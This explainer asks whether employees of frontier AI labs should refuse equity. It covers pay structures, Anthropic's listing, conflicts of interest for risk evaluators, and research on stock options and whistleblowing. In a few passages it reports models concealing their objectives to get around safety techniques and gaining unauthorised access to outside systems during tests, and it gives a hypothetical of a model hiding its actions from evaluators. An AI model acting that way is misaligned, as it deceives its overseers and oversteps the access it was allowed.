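# Should employees of frontier AI labs refuse company equity?

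## How are employees of frontier AI labs paid?

Frontier AI labs are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (the AI division of Google's parent company, Alphabet). Like most technology companies, they pay their staff partly in cash and partly in equity, meaning pay whose value rises and falls with the company's. The equity is often the larger part, and it has made thousands of employees millionaires, at least on paper.

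Some employees with equity also help decide whether a model is safe to train further or release. If a lab slows down or holds back a product for safety reasons, its value may fall, making everyone's equity worth less. This raises the question of whether employees should refuse equity. An employee can refuse it without the lab's agreement and take a pay cut, but the lab must agree to a no-stock package, a job offer that replaces equity with cash of similar value.

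### The forms equity takes

Labs rarely hand a new employee shares outright. They usually grant stock options or restricted stock units.

An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, which companies normally set at the share's value on the day of the grant. If the share is worth S and the strike price is K, using the option brings in S − K, and nobody uses it when S is below K. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions hold. The employee pays nothing for it, so it is worth S. The difference shows when prices fall. Suppose a share drops from $100 to $70. A restricted stock unit loses 30 percent of its value, while an option with a strike price of $80 goes from a $20 gain to nothing. (An option with a very low strike price behaves almost exactly like a share, which is the position of most early employees at a successful company.)

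For years, OpenAI gave employees its own form of equity-like pay, called profit participation units. Its commercial arm sat under a nonprofit and capped what investors and staff could earn, so it had no ordinary shares to give. Each unit was a claim on part of the commercial arm's future profits, up to the cap. The units worked much like restricted stock units for employees, who came to own them over time and could sometimes sell them to investors. OpenAI moved to ordinary stock when it restructured in October 2025.

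Some stock is not equity in this sense. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for prospective shareholders, describes a class of stock for employees other than the co-founders. It carries votes on a few matters but no economic rights, so employees neither gain nor lose money on it when the company's value changes.

### One grant, from offer to sale

In a hypothetical example, an engineer named Maya joins a private lab whose shares investors last bought at $25. Her offer includes 48,000 restricted stock units, worth $1.2 million at that price. These vest over four years, meaning that she gradually comes to own them as long as she stays in the job.

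Her contract also has a twelve-month cliff, the minimum time she must work there before any equity vests. If Maya leaves after eleven months, she gets no equity. At twelve months, a quarter of the grant vests at once, and 1,000 units vest each month after that.

Maya cannot easily sell her shares while the lab is private, because they have no open market and the company usually restricts who may buy them. Her first chance comes at month 18 in a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff of a private company may sell some shares to investors. The lab lets each person sell a fifth of their vested shares, so Maya sells 3,600 for $180,000. The lab lists on the stock market at month 30, but Maya cannot sell until the end of the lockup, a period after a listing during which insiders may not sell. By then the price has dropped from $80 to $60 a share, and she sells all the shares she can.

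| Month | Event | Share price | Vested shares she holds afterwards | Unvested units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Offer | $25 | none | 48,000 ($1,200,000) |
| 12 | Cliff passes | $40 | 12,000 ($480,000) | 36,000 ($1,440,000) |
| 18 | Tender offer | $50 | 14,400 ($720,000) | 30,000 ($1,500,000) |
| 30 | Listing | $80 | 26,400 ($2,112,000) | 18,000 ($1,440,000) |
| 36 | Lockup ends, she sells | $60 | none | 12,000 ($720,000) |

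Taxes would greatly reduce each of these sums, and real contracts are more complicated. Private companies often add a second condition to restricted stock units, such as a stock market listing, so that staff don't owe tax on shares they can't sell. In the last row, Maya has sold every share she owns but still has $720,000 at stake in the company, because she can't sell the unvested part of her grant. Companies also tend to issue new grants to people they want to keep, so a valued employee may always have unvested shares.

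Tender offers have become very large. By June 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI bought almost $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, without outside investors, at a company valuation of $852 billion.

### How much the equity is worth

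OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That totals about $6 billion, or 46 percent of the company's revenue. The percentage was originally a projection, but the leaked accounts described in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (Edwards, 2026) show revenue of $13 billion, which gives the same share.

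OpenAI's stock pay per employee was 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies before they went public, according to a Wall Street Journal comparison reported by TechSpot. The comparison used data from Equilar, a pay research firm. Technology companies about to go public have spent an average of about 6 percent of revenue on stock pay, though Google spent 15 percent and the data-analysis company Palantir spent 33 percent.

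Star researchers receive far more than most employees, so the average of $1.5 million is not what a typical employee gets. The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary show cash and shares separately. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) gives an average headcount of 110 and a total staff cost of £258 million. Of that, £87 million went on salaries and £168 million on shares, according to BriefTea's summary of the accounts, *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. The average person in that office therefore received about £790,000 in salary and £1.5 million in shares. Refusing the shares with nothing in return would have cost that person roughly two thirds of their pay, but left them with a salary most people would consider enormous.

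OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is an exception. Fore notes that he owns no equity in the company and earned $76,001 in 2024, but has a fortune of about $3.1 billion, partly from investments in other companies.

The closest comparable figure for Anthropic includes all forms of pay. An update to its prospectus reported $1.7 billion of employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates this as $106,920 per employee per month, which would be about $1.28 million over a year. Much of it is stock rather than cash, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*. Stock pay alone must therefore have been below $1.28 million per employee, somewhat less than OpenAI's average for 2025. It was also smaller relative to revenue. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion over the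 first nine months of 2026, so total compensation in the third quarter was around 15 percent of an average quarter's revenue.

These yearly figures badly understate what the equity can turn out to be worth, because companies generally record an award at its value on the day they grant it. If the share price then rises tenfold, the recorded pay doesn't include the employee's gain.

### Anthropic's listing

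Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. On November 18, 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each for a listing on the Nasdaq exchange, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Existing holders sold only 24 million of those shares. The rest were new shares that the company sold to raise money. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy more, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares.

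According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), employees at that point held around 1.8 billion options with an average strike price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, the options were worth about $144 billion and the other awards about $91 billion. The total is close to the $232 billion estimated in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026), or about $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees. The amounts again vary widely between employees. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and about 600 early employees have more than $100 million, which would leave close to half the staff below $10 million.

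Almost none of this was cash. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to a tenth of their stock on the first trading day, but most of the rest stayed locked up for months. Meanwhile, the share price swung widely. It opened at $111.50 on November 19, closed that day at $97.17 and had slipped to $87.64 by November 23 (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). Later that week it fell as low as $73.85, well under the offer price, before recovering to $106.45 on November 30 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On December 3 it was $121 (*Anthropic-Aktie*, 2026).

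### Why labs pay this way

Paying employees in stock saves cash, which is reason enough for a company in OpenAI's position to do it. OpenAI lost $21 billion on revenue of $13 billion, and it would have needed to raise about $6 billion more if it had paid its staff the same amounts in cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost instead, because each new share reduces the fraction of the company that an existing share represents.

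Stock also makes it expensive for employees to leave. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set off a bidding war in 2025 by offering senior AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and hired more than 20 people away from OpenAI. TechSpot reports that OpenAI responded with one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions. The Information, a technology news site, found that Google had given select DeepMind researchers special grants of restricted stock, worth up to millions of dollars each, to counter OpenAI's offers.

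Companies also grant equity to share their gains with staff and, by doing so, to shape how staff think about the company. Cooley's *executive compensation*, from a law firm that advises companies on listings, includes a typical sample of prospectus language. The company in the sample believes that equity awards will "create an ownership culture" and align executives' interests with those of stockholders. This is boilerplate, but it deserves to be taken at face value. Companies intend equity, in part, to make staff care about the share price.

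### Three effects on the person who holds it

People who argue about equity at AI labs often run together three effects that have different causes and different remedies.

**Price exposure** is how much money a person gains or loses when the company's value changes. It covers unvested equity as well as vested, provided the person expects to stay long enough to collect. Anthropic's numbers give a sense of the scale. Divide 2.9 billion options and other awards by 5,300 employees and the average is about 547,000 each, so every dollar on the share price moves the average employee's holding by more than half a million dollars. Between the late November low and December 3 the average holding gained nearly $26 million. (Early hires pull that average far up, and a recent recruit would have seen a small fraction of it. Still, a small fraction of $26 million is a lot of money.)

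How much of this exposure is to AI depends on the company. When bad news lowers the value of a company's AI models, an employee's loss is the value of their holding, multiplied by the fraction of the company's value that rests on those models, multiplied by the proportion by which the models' value falls. Anthropic sells little besides its models, so that fraction is close to 1. Alphabet also has search advertising, YouTube and a cloud business. If frontier models made up a quarter of Alphabet's value (an invented figure) and a safety scare halved the value of frontier models everywhere, someone with $2 million in Anthropic shares would lose about $1 million, while someone with $2 million in Alphabet shares would lose $250,000. Alphabet's true fraction may well be higher, since its other products now use AI too. But Alphabet's shares are publicly traded, so outside the blackout periods around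 its financial results, a Google employee can sell shares as soon as they vest and put the money into something unrelated to AI.

**The reason to stay until vesting** is separate, because it depends only on equity that the employee doesn't yet own. In month eleven Maya has a very strong reason not to quit or get fired, since 12,000 units depend on her staying a few more weeks. OpenAI has weakened this incentive for new hires. In April 2025 it cut its cliff from twelve months to six, and later that year it dropped the cliff. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking*, the aim was to relieve new staff of the fear that they might lose their job before their first shares arrived. The change probably also makes it a little less risky to raise an unwelcome safety concern in one's fourth month, though OpenAI's motive seems to have been competition for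 talent. It doesn't change employees' exposure to the share price. Even a very large unvested grant doesn't always keep someone from leaving. Kabir notes that a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion left after a year.

**The company's hold over people who leave** comes from vested equity, which a private company may still control. A former employee may need the company's permission to sell, or an invitation to the next tender offer. Someone with options often has only about three months after leaving to pay the strike price or lose them. The contract may also allow the company to cancel vested units. Until 2024 OpenAI used this power in its exit papers, which tied a leaver's vested units to a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. A person in that position can have resigned years ago and still have millions of dollars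 that depend on staying on good terms with a former employer. By contrast, someone who leaves Google with vested shares in an ordinary brokerage account can sell them without Google's involvement.

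## How could owning shares distort an employee's judgement about safety?

Risk evaluators, the employees who help judge whether a model is safe, mostly hold the same kind of equity as everyone else at their lab. In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), Adam Scholl calls this an "extreme conflict of interest". A person has a conflict of interest when private gain could pull them away from a duty, whether or not they give in to it, so Scholl isn't accusing any particular evaluator of dishonesty.

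The argument has three steps:

1. Labs pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who judge whether new models are safe to build and release.
2. That equity will probably lose value if the lab stops building and releasing models.
3. So the people whose job is to sound the alarm stand to lose a lot of money if they sound it.

The third step also assumes that somebody acts on the warning. If nobody does, the company carries on as before and the evaluator's shares keep their value. And a possible loss leads to bad judgement only if it changes what people conclude or do.

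The first step is hard to dispute, and the sums have grown since Scholl wrote in September 2024. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to some of its own overseers, the five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have a large say in who sits on the company's board. It describes them to prospective shareholders as "financially disinterested". *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it designed the arrangement to minimise the trustees' exposure to its financial performance, so that they can judge independently. But the trustees presumably learn much of what they know about a model's dangers from staff who do have that exposure.

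### Biased belief and self-interest

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, agrees that the conflict is real and describes two ways it could do harm. Equity might bias what people believe, for instance when they evaluate a model. Or owning shares might make people want something other than what is best for the world, even if they see the situation clearly.

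Suppose two evaluators, Priya and Tom, each own $4 million in shares. They test the same model and find that it conceals what it is doing in 6 runs out of 400. Priya suspects a flaw in the test, finds one that could explain four of the six runs, and signs off. She would not have looked for a flaw if the result had been clean. Tom concludes that the model is dangerous, works out how a delay would affect the value of his shares, and writes a vague report.

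Tom is acting deliberately, so a lab can deter him with rules and the threat of getting caught. These measures won't deter Priya, because she believes her report is correct. To catch her mistake, the lab needs to have someone else repeat the work, or to set a pass mark before anyone sees the results.

Anthropic seems to worry about people like Tom. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also reportedly expressed concern that AI workers are putting money ahead of the mission. The interview question might screen out a few candidates who admit they mainly want the money, but it wouldn't screen out Priya, who would give an excellent answer and mean it.

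Equity can sway even honourable people, because they too rationalise when the facts are unclear. Labs have so little ability to measure the risks of their models that it will rarely be obvious, in any given decision, that lives are at stake. If dangerous models were easy to recognise, it would be a good objection that anyone whose judgement equity can sway is the wrong person for the job.

The evidence about safety may soon leave more room for shares to distort an employee's judgement. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure how aligned the models are (roughly, how far they pursue the goals their developers intended) "may decline as a result".

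### What an alarm costs the person who raises it

It's possible to put a rough price on the temptation Tom faces. An employee's expected loss from raising an alarm is

S × d × q

where S is the value of their shares, d is the fraction by which the price falls if the company acts, and q is the added chance that the company acts because of this person. Note that q is a difference between two probabilities. If the company had a 30 percent chance of delaying the release anyway, and the employee's warning raises that to 40 percent, q is 10 percent.

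Suppose an employee owns $4 million in shares, and their price would fall by 5 percent if the company acted on the employee's safety warning. The employee would then lose $200,000. Since the warning raises the chance of that by only 10 percentage points, the expected loss from giving it is $20,000.

The calculation would be very different for a founder who could decide alone. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Canelakes cites a value of $112 billion for that portion at the listing price of $83 a share. Their total equity was therefore worth $140 billion, an average of $20 billion each. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives each of them about 240 million shares, which comes to the same average at that price. A founder who gave away 80 percent would keep $4 billion. A 5 percent fall in the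 share price would cost that founder $200 million, and q would be 100 percent because they wouldn't need to persuade anyone.

These are illustrations, and the values of d and q are guesses. The table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Who raises the alarm | Shares (S) | Price fall (d) | Added chance (q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with little influence | $4 million | 5% | 0.5% | $1,000 |
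| Employee with some influence | $4 million | 5% | 10% | $20,000 |
| Same influence, with Anthropic's average holding at its listing | $44 million | 5% | 10% | $220,000 |
| Founder deciding alone, after giving away 80% | $4 billion | 5% | 100% | $200 million |
| Founder deciding alone, who keeps everything | $20 billion | 5% | 100% | $1 billion |

(The last row is there because the founders' pledge isn't legally binding.)

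Nobody at Anthropic decides entirely alone whether to release a model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that under the company's safety policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final word on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other companies already pose. Still, those two officials, one of whom is a co-founder, are much more likely than almost anyone else to determine the outcome. People with the most say over a release also tend to have the most to lose from delaying it.

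The formula measures losses in dollars, though, and a dollar matters less to someone very rich. A founder whose $4 billion becomes $3.8 billion can still buy almost everything they could before. A junior employee counting on their shares to buy a house might feel a much smaller loss more keenly. But a founder may care about more than their own spending. The same fall would shrink the $16 billion they had promised to charity by $800 million, and a sincere philanthropist could easily mind that more.

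A small q also offers little reassurance, because the formula describes someone who calculates, as Tom does, and Priya doesn't. Her general view of her employer, or of whether people exaggerate the dangers of AI, could shift towards what is comfortable to believe simply because she owns a lot of the company's stock, even if nobody ever asks her about a release. In a company where thousands of people own the same stock, their views would all tend to shift the same way, making it less likely that a suspicious colleague would correct a complacent one.

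### Does caution really lower the share price?

Scholl says only that the equity "seems likely to decline" if a lab stops releasing models. A hypothetical example from Sharma helps show why it might. A lab has promised customers a new model and reserved the computing capacity to run it. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter's revenue.

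As a rough estimate, if a three-month delay pushed all of a company's future profits back by three months, and investors wanted a return of 12 percent a year, the company would be worth about 3 percent less. The fall would be larger if customers left permanently for a rival, and smaller if the delay affected only one of many products.

Market reactions have been of a similar size or larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4 percent on news that its revenue had grown "only" 45 percent in three months, and that traders already knew the company had been through a difficult period. In September 2026 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company with a large stake in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13 percent in a day. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, links the fall to a wider drop in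 AI stocks on calls for a slowdown. SoftBank had also just borrowed more than it had planned, so those calls may not explain the whole fall. An industry-wide slowdown also differs from a delay at one lab, which loses ground to its rivals. On this evidence, 5 percent looks like a reasonable guess for a serious delay and is probably too low for a halt.

For comparison, Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 percent on their second day of trading, according to Canelakes. Someone with $4 million of them lost $340,000 that day. An evaluator who has got used to swings like that might shrug off 5 percent. (Or they might be checking the price every hour.)

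Employees' expectations of investors also matter, because employees have to make decisions before the share price moves. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raises the possibility that some investors would discount Anthropic's stock because the company must weigh the public benefit against their interests. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used its prospectus to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he's right, the company presumably expects investors to dislike such sacrifices, and its staff could reasonably expect the same.

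But accidents lower the price as well. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes lists what a model that misbehaves could cost investors, including legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployments and the trust of business customers. An evaluator who prevents such an accident protects their own shares. To allow for this, the formula needs another term:

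S × q × (d − a × D)

Here a is the chance of an accident that the company avoids by acting, and D is the fraction of the company's value that the accident would destroy. If an accident would halve the share price and its chance is 2 percent, the same employee with $4 million has an expected loss of $16,000 from raising the alarm, down from $20,000. At 10 percent the expected loss is zero, and at 20 percent the employee has an expected gain of $20,000.

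Equity gives staff a good reason to prevent accidents that are likely and would badly hurt the company. This incentive may cover a lot of ordinary safety work, such as stopping an AI agent from deleting a customer's files. It probably doesn't cover near misses, because investors seem to forgive them. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, the company sold its shares for more than the marketed range of $70 to $78. The incidents plainly didn't scare many buyers away, but this is weak evidence that investors forgive near misses, because demand for the listing was enormous.

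The bigger problem with relying on shareholders' caution is that D can never exceed 1, because a shareholder can't lose more than the shares are worth, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. With d at 5 percent, the calculation favours release whenever the chance of an accident is below 5 percent, even if the accident would kill millions of people. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry as a whole might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The victims would bear any losses that the company and its insurers couldn't pay. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote so much about the risks to investors and so little about the risks to everyone else. That emphasis is unsurprising, because a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it's a fair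 guide to which harms move a share price.

Shareholders also have less reason to be cautious because a delay for safety costs them money now, whereas an accident might come years later, after they have sold. Most holders of Anthropic stock have to wait at most 180 days after the listing to sell, according to Canelakes, although employees must wait longer to sell unvested equity.

Employees also have interests beyond their shares. An AI system that killed everyone would kill the evaluators and their children too. Suppose a release carries a 1 percent chance of that, and a delay would remove the danger but cost an evaluator $200,000. Many people with $4 million would pay $200,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying, even without considering anyone else. So for extinction, self-interest favors caution, provided the evaluator sees the risk clearly. The argument that equity corrupts people who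 see the risks clearly is stronger for harms that would fall mainly on strangers, such as a cyberattack on hospitals in another country.

Owning shares could bias an employee's estimate of the risk. Priya has as much reason as anyone to avoid extinction, but she won't act on that reason if her shares have helped persuade her that the chance of extinction is one in a million.

### Do colleagues matter more than shares?

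In a public discussion of Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, an employee with equity in the company said their shares have little effect on their decisions. When they argue internally for something that would cost Anthropic money, they don't notice their shares influencing them, and they aren't sure they have ever thought about their shares at such times. They said they had found it easy to pledge half their equity to charity, and that they would put much more effort into reducing their taxes if the value of their stock guided their decisions.

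The same employee thinks that a person's social and professional surroundings distort their views far more than equity does, and guesses that a decision like living in Berkeley or San Francisco has at least ten times the effect. The pressures they list on their own thinking include a stable, high-status job, the pleasure of being in the know, and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings, though they say other people might differ.

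Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. This seems right. Priya never thought about her shares either. The employee accepted that outsiders should find such an effect fairly plausible, but remained confident in their own case. The points about taxes and charity are better evidence, because they concern what the employee does rather than what they notice. But they mostly show that the employee isn't greedy. A person can neglect their tax planning, give away half their wealth, and still enjoy believing that their company is doing good.

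The claim about surroundings is plausible, and people outside the labs make it too. Ortutay quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, who describes Silicon Valley "echo chambers" where people really think their work is for the good of humanity. Kreps adds that someone immersed in that environment might not ask the right questions. This is an expert's impression, though, and the employee's factor of ten is a guess.

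If the employee is right, an evaluator who refuses equity removes a small bias but still has a large one. Refusal would then be less valuable than Scholl's argument suggests, though equity still wouldn't be harmless. One person in the discussion accepted the same premise but drew nearly the opposite lesson, that employees should turn down equity and also have an explicit plan for resisting the views of the people they spend the most time with.

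The two pressures are probably also connected. If owning shares makes each of an evaluator's colleagues slightly more optimistic, the evaluator spends all day among more optimistic people. An employee who refuses equity can't change that, but a lab that paid a whole evaluation team in cash could change both the team's surroundings and each member's incentives.

Cash pay can also distort judgement, because, as Carlsmith points out, people may avoid causing trouble in order to protect a salary. Suppose an evaluator earns $400,000 in cash and thinks that raising an alarm adds 5 percent to the chance that their manager will fire them, after which they would need a year to find an equally good job. Their expected loss is $20,000, the same amount that the employee with $4 million in shares stood to lose through the share price. If the evaluator also had $1.5 million in unvested equity, the same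 5 percent chance of dismissal would add $75,000 to the expected loss.

An evaluator who earns only a salary still has a reason to avoid annoying their manager, but the lab can weaken that reason by protecting people who give honest warnings. If the evaluator also owns shares, the lab can't protect the value of those shares, because it can't promise that a warning won't lower the price.

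## What evidence is there that shares change what employees do?

No published study appears to compare lab employees who hold equity with colleagues who don't. Such a study would be hard to run, because almost everyone at a lab holds equity and the few who refuse it probably differ from their colleagues in other ways. The nearest research concerns stock pay in other industries, and much of it is about accounting.

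### Stock options and whistleblowing

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied companies whose shareholders had sued them for misreporting their finances. They asked whether these companies gave ordinary employees more stock options than other companies did, and whether the options kept employees from reporting the wrongdoing. The sample included 784 lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, covering a combined 1,243 years of alleged violations (Athens CEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few*, 2016).

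| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, until discovery | 2.49% |
| Control companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies with no whistleblower | 2.44% |
| Misreporting companies with a whistleblower | 1.37% |

Among companies that misreported their finances, those that avoided a whistleblower had granted employees 78 percent more options than those that faced one. Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a financial reason to stay quiet. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so an employee with options gains as long as nobody finds out.

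In a published discussion of the study, Sloan (2016) calls this evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. Company size might explain the pattern instead. *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) found that, among 798 listed American companies, those with broad option plans had 970 employees on average, while those without had 10,032. A small company has fewer people who might blow the whistle, whatever it pays them, and simple averages like those in the table can't separate the effect of size from the effect of options. Broad option plans also seem an odd way to buy silence, because a manager who needs three accountants to keep quiet doesn't have to give options to hundreds of people who know nothing about the fraud.

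Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who gets which kind of pay, even if only in a hypothetical scenario. For *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson recruited 211 people, mostly managers and executives, who had received options in their own jobs. Each read about a department manager who discovers that a superior is disguising expenses as assets, which makes profits look higher. Options make up about 80 percent of the manager's pay. The researchers varied whether the first options vest the next day or in four years, and whether the options are worth anything at the current share price. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to report the superior through an anonymous hotline.

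People with valuable options about to vest were the most willing to report, with an average of 6.04, though they should have been the least willing if options simply bought silence. Across all versions, option holders averaged 5.69, against 5.85 for a control group of 216 salaried employees, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The control group was not a very good one, since 57 percent of its members had held options at some point. The answers are also weak evidence of what people would actually do, because saying you would report a fraud carries no risk and nearly everyone likes to think they would.

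Among the same participants, 65 percent of those whose options were about to vest said they would sell their stock if they discovered the fraud, after which they would lose little by reporting it. Most participants recognised that selling would be insider trading, meaning illegal trading on information the public doesn't have.

Whether employees can sell their shares therefore seems to matter. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, compared managers who held restricted stock with managers who held unrestricted stock. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to blow the whistle when a large reward was on offer, but could discourage whistleblowing when there was no such reward. Unvested equity at a lab is among the most restricted kinds of stock. American law offers large rewards to whistleblowers who report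 violations of securities law, but an employee who reports a dangerous model would not normally qualify.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment on wrongdoing that enriches a firm at the public's expense, which is closer to the worry about AI than shareholder fraud is. Offering people money significantly increased whistleblowing and did little to weaken their other motives for it. This is fairly good evidence that money affects the decision to report harm to strangers. The experiment tested rewards for reporting rather than financial losses from it, but losses probably affect the decision too.

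### Injuries, recalls and reported profits

Some findings on matters other than whistleblowing favour equity. In the mid-2000s a new American accounting rule made companies count stock options as an expense, and many then granted fewer of them. Researchers could use this change to study the effects of options because the rule affected some companies much more than others, for reasons unrelated to how well they treated their workers.

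*Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* (2025) uses the rule change to study injuries and reports that giving ordinary staff options reduces them. The likely reasons are that options keep experienced people in their jobs and encourage them to look out for one another. The effect was larger where workers change employers often. The paper's tests rule out reduced whistleblowing about hazards as the explanation.

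Research on chief executives used the same rule and reached nearly the opposite result. *Are CEOs Encouraged to Take Too Much Risk?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) reports that workplace misconduct became rarer and less severe after the rule took effect, and argues that options encourage chief executives to take risks at their employees' expense. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to recall products later. The relationship was weaker for chief executives who had founded the company or had long held the job.

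The two sets of results are compatible. Workers already want to prevent injuries because they are the ones who get hurt, and options give them another reason by making them care more about the company. The chief executive doesn't work on the factory floor and profits from risks that other people bear. A lab's employees are like the workers when a model threatens everyone, including them, but more like the chief executive when it mainly threatens strangers.

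The findings about chief executives also depend partly on their being paid in options, which limit their loss if a gamble fails. Early employees at Anthropic have options too, but with strike prices so low that they would still lose a great deal if a gamble failed.

Researchers disagree about whether employee equity makes company accounts more or less honest. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when companies increased option pay for ordinary staff, they also did more to manipulate their reported profits, mostly by changing real business activity (for example, cutting a research budget to hit a quarterly target) rather than by adjusting the bookkeeping. The relationship was weaker at more closely monitored companies. *Keeping them honest?* (2023), by contrast, presents broad employee ownership as a check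 on managers, because it narrows the gap between what managers know and what owners know.

### Do shares motivate people or select them?

Oyer and Schaefer asked why companies give options to people who can barely affect the share price. They considered whether options motivate staff, attract a certain kind of recruit, or stop people from leaving. They then used pay packages at 216 companies to work out what would have to be true for each explanation to make sense.

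Motivation was a poor explanation for the option grants. One company in the data had more than 10,000 employees and paid middle managers a salary of about $90,000, plus options worth $272,000. Each manager's options covered roughly a millionth of the company. For the grant to be worthwhile as motivation, the manager would have to produce an extra $63,500 a year through effort that cost them about two cents, while the risk of holding the options cost them $22,600. If managers could add that much value with so little effort, the company could surely find a better way to get them to do it.

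Oyer and Schaefer make an exception for employees who can greatly affect the company's value with almost no effort, in ways the company can hardly observe. Options might work as an incentive for them. Very few middle managers are in that position, but a risk evaluator may be. At Anthropic's listing price, a delay that cut the company's value by 3 percent would have erased $45 billion. Signing off on a test takes no effort, and nobody can easily tell how hard the evaluator looked for problems. The finding that options don't motivate ordinary staff is therefore weak evidence that equity has no effect on evaluators.

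Selection and retention explained the data much better. At 205 of the 216 companies, an employee who wasn't too averse to risk and expected the share price to rise 25 percent a year would have preferred the options to cash that cost the company the same amount. So options tend to attract people who are optimistic about the company.

If labs work the same way, some of the apparent effect of equity comes from whom they hire. An evaluator might have believed in the company before owning any of it, in which case refusing the equity would not change their outlook. A simple comparison between employees with and without shares at a lab would have the same problem, because any difference might have existed before any shares vested. However, employees who are optimistic about the share price aren't necessarily optimistic about safety. Many people at these companies think AI will be both enormously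 profitable and very dangerous.

Two other studies suggest that equity influences employees more through their feelings about the company than through financial self-interest. *Employee Ownership and Promotive Voice* (Cooper, Fang and Wan, 2025) analysed answers from 16,557 employees at 14 American companies with share plans or profit sharing. Employees in these schemes made more suggestions for improving the company, partly because they felt that the company was theirs. Believing that their financial interests matched the company's did not explain the link at all. Peter Cappelli and Martin Conyon studied about 4,500 employees of one large company over more than seven years, according to NCEO (2011), an organisation that provides information on employee ownership. Cappelli and Conyon concluded that people who cash in their options come to feel that they owe the company something in return.

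A sense of ownership could make an evaluator more careful or more protective. Cooper and colleagues measured suggestions, which managers usually welcome, so their result doesn't show that the same employees would be quicker to say a product should not be released. If equity mostly creates attachment and gratitude, it would affect a sincere evaluator like Priya more than a calculating one like Tom.

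### Biased judgement in auditors

The best evidence on sincere but biased judgement comes from three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). In the first, 139 professional auditors read five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company under review had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had. The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the other half.

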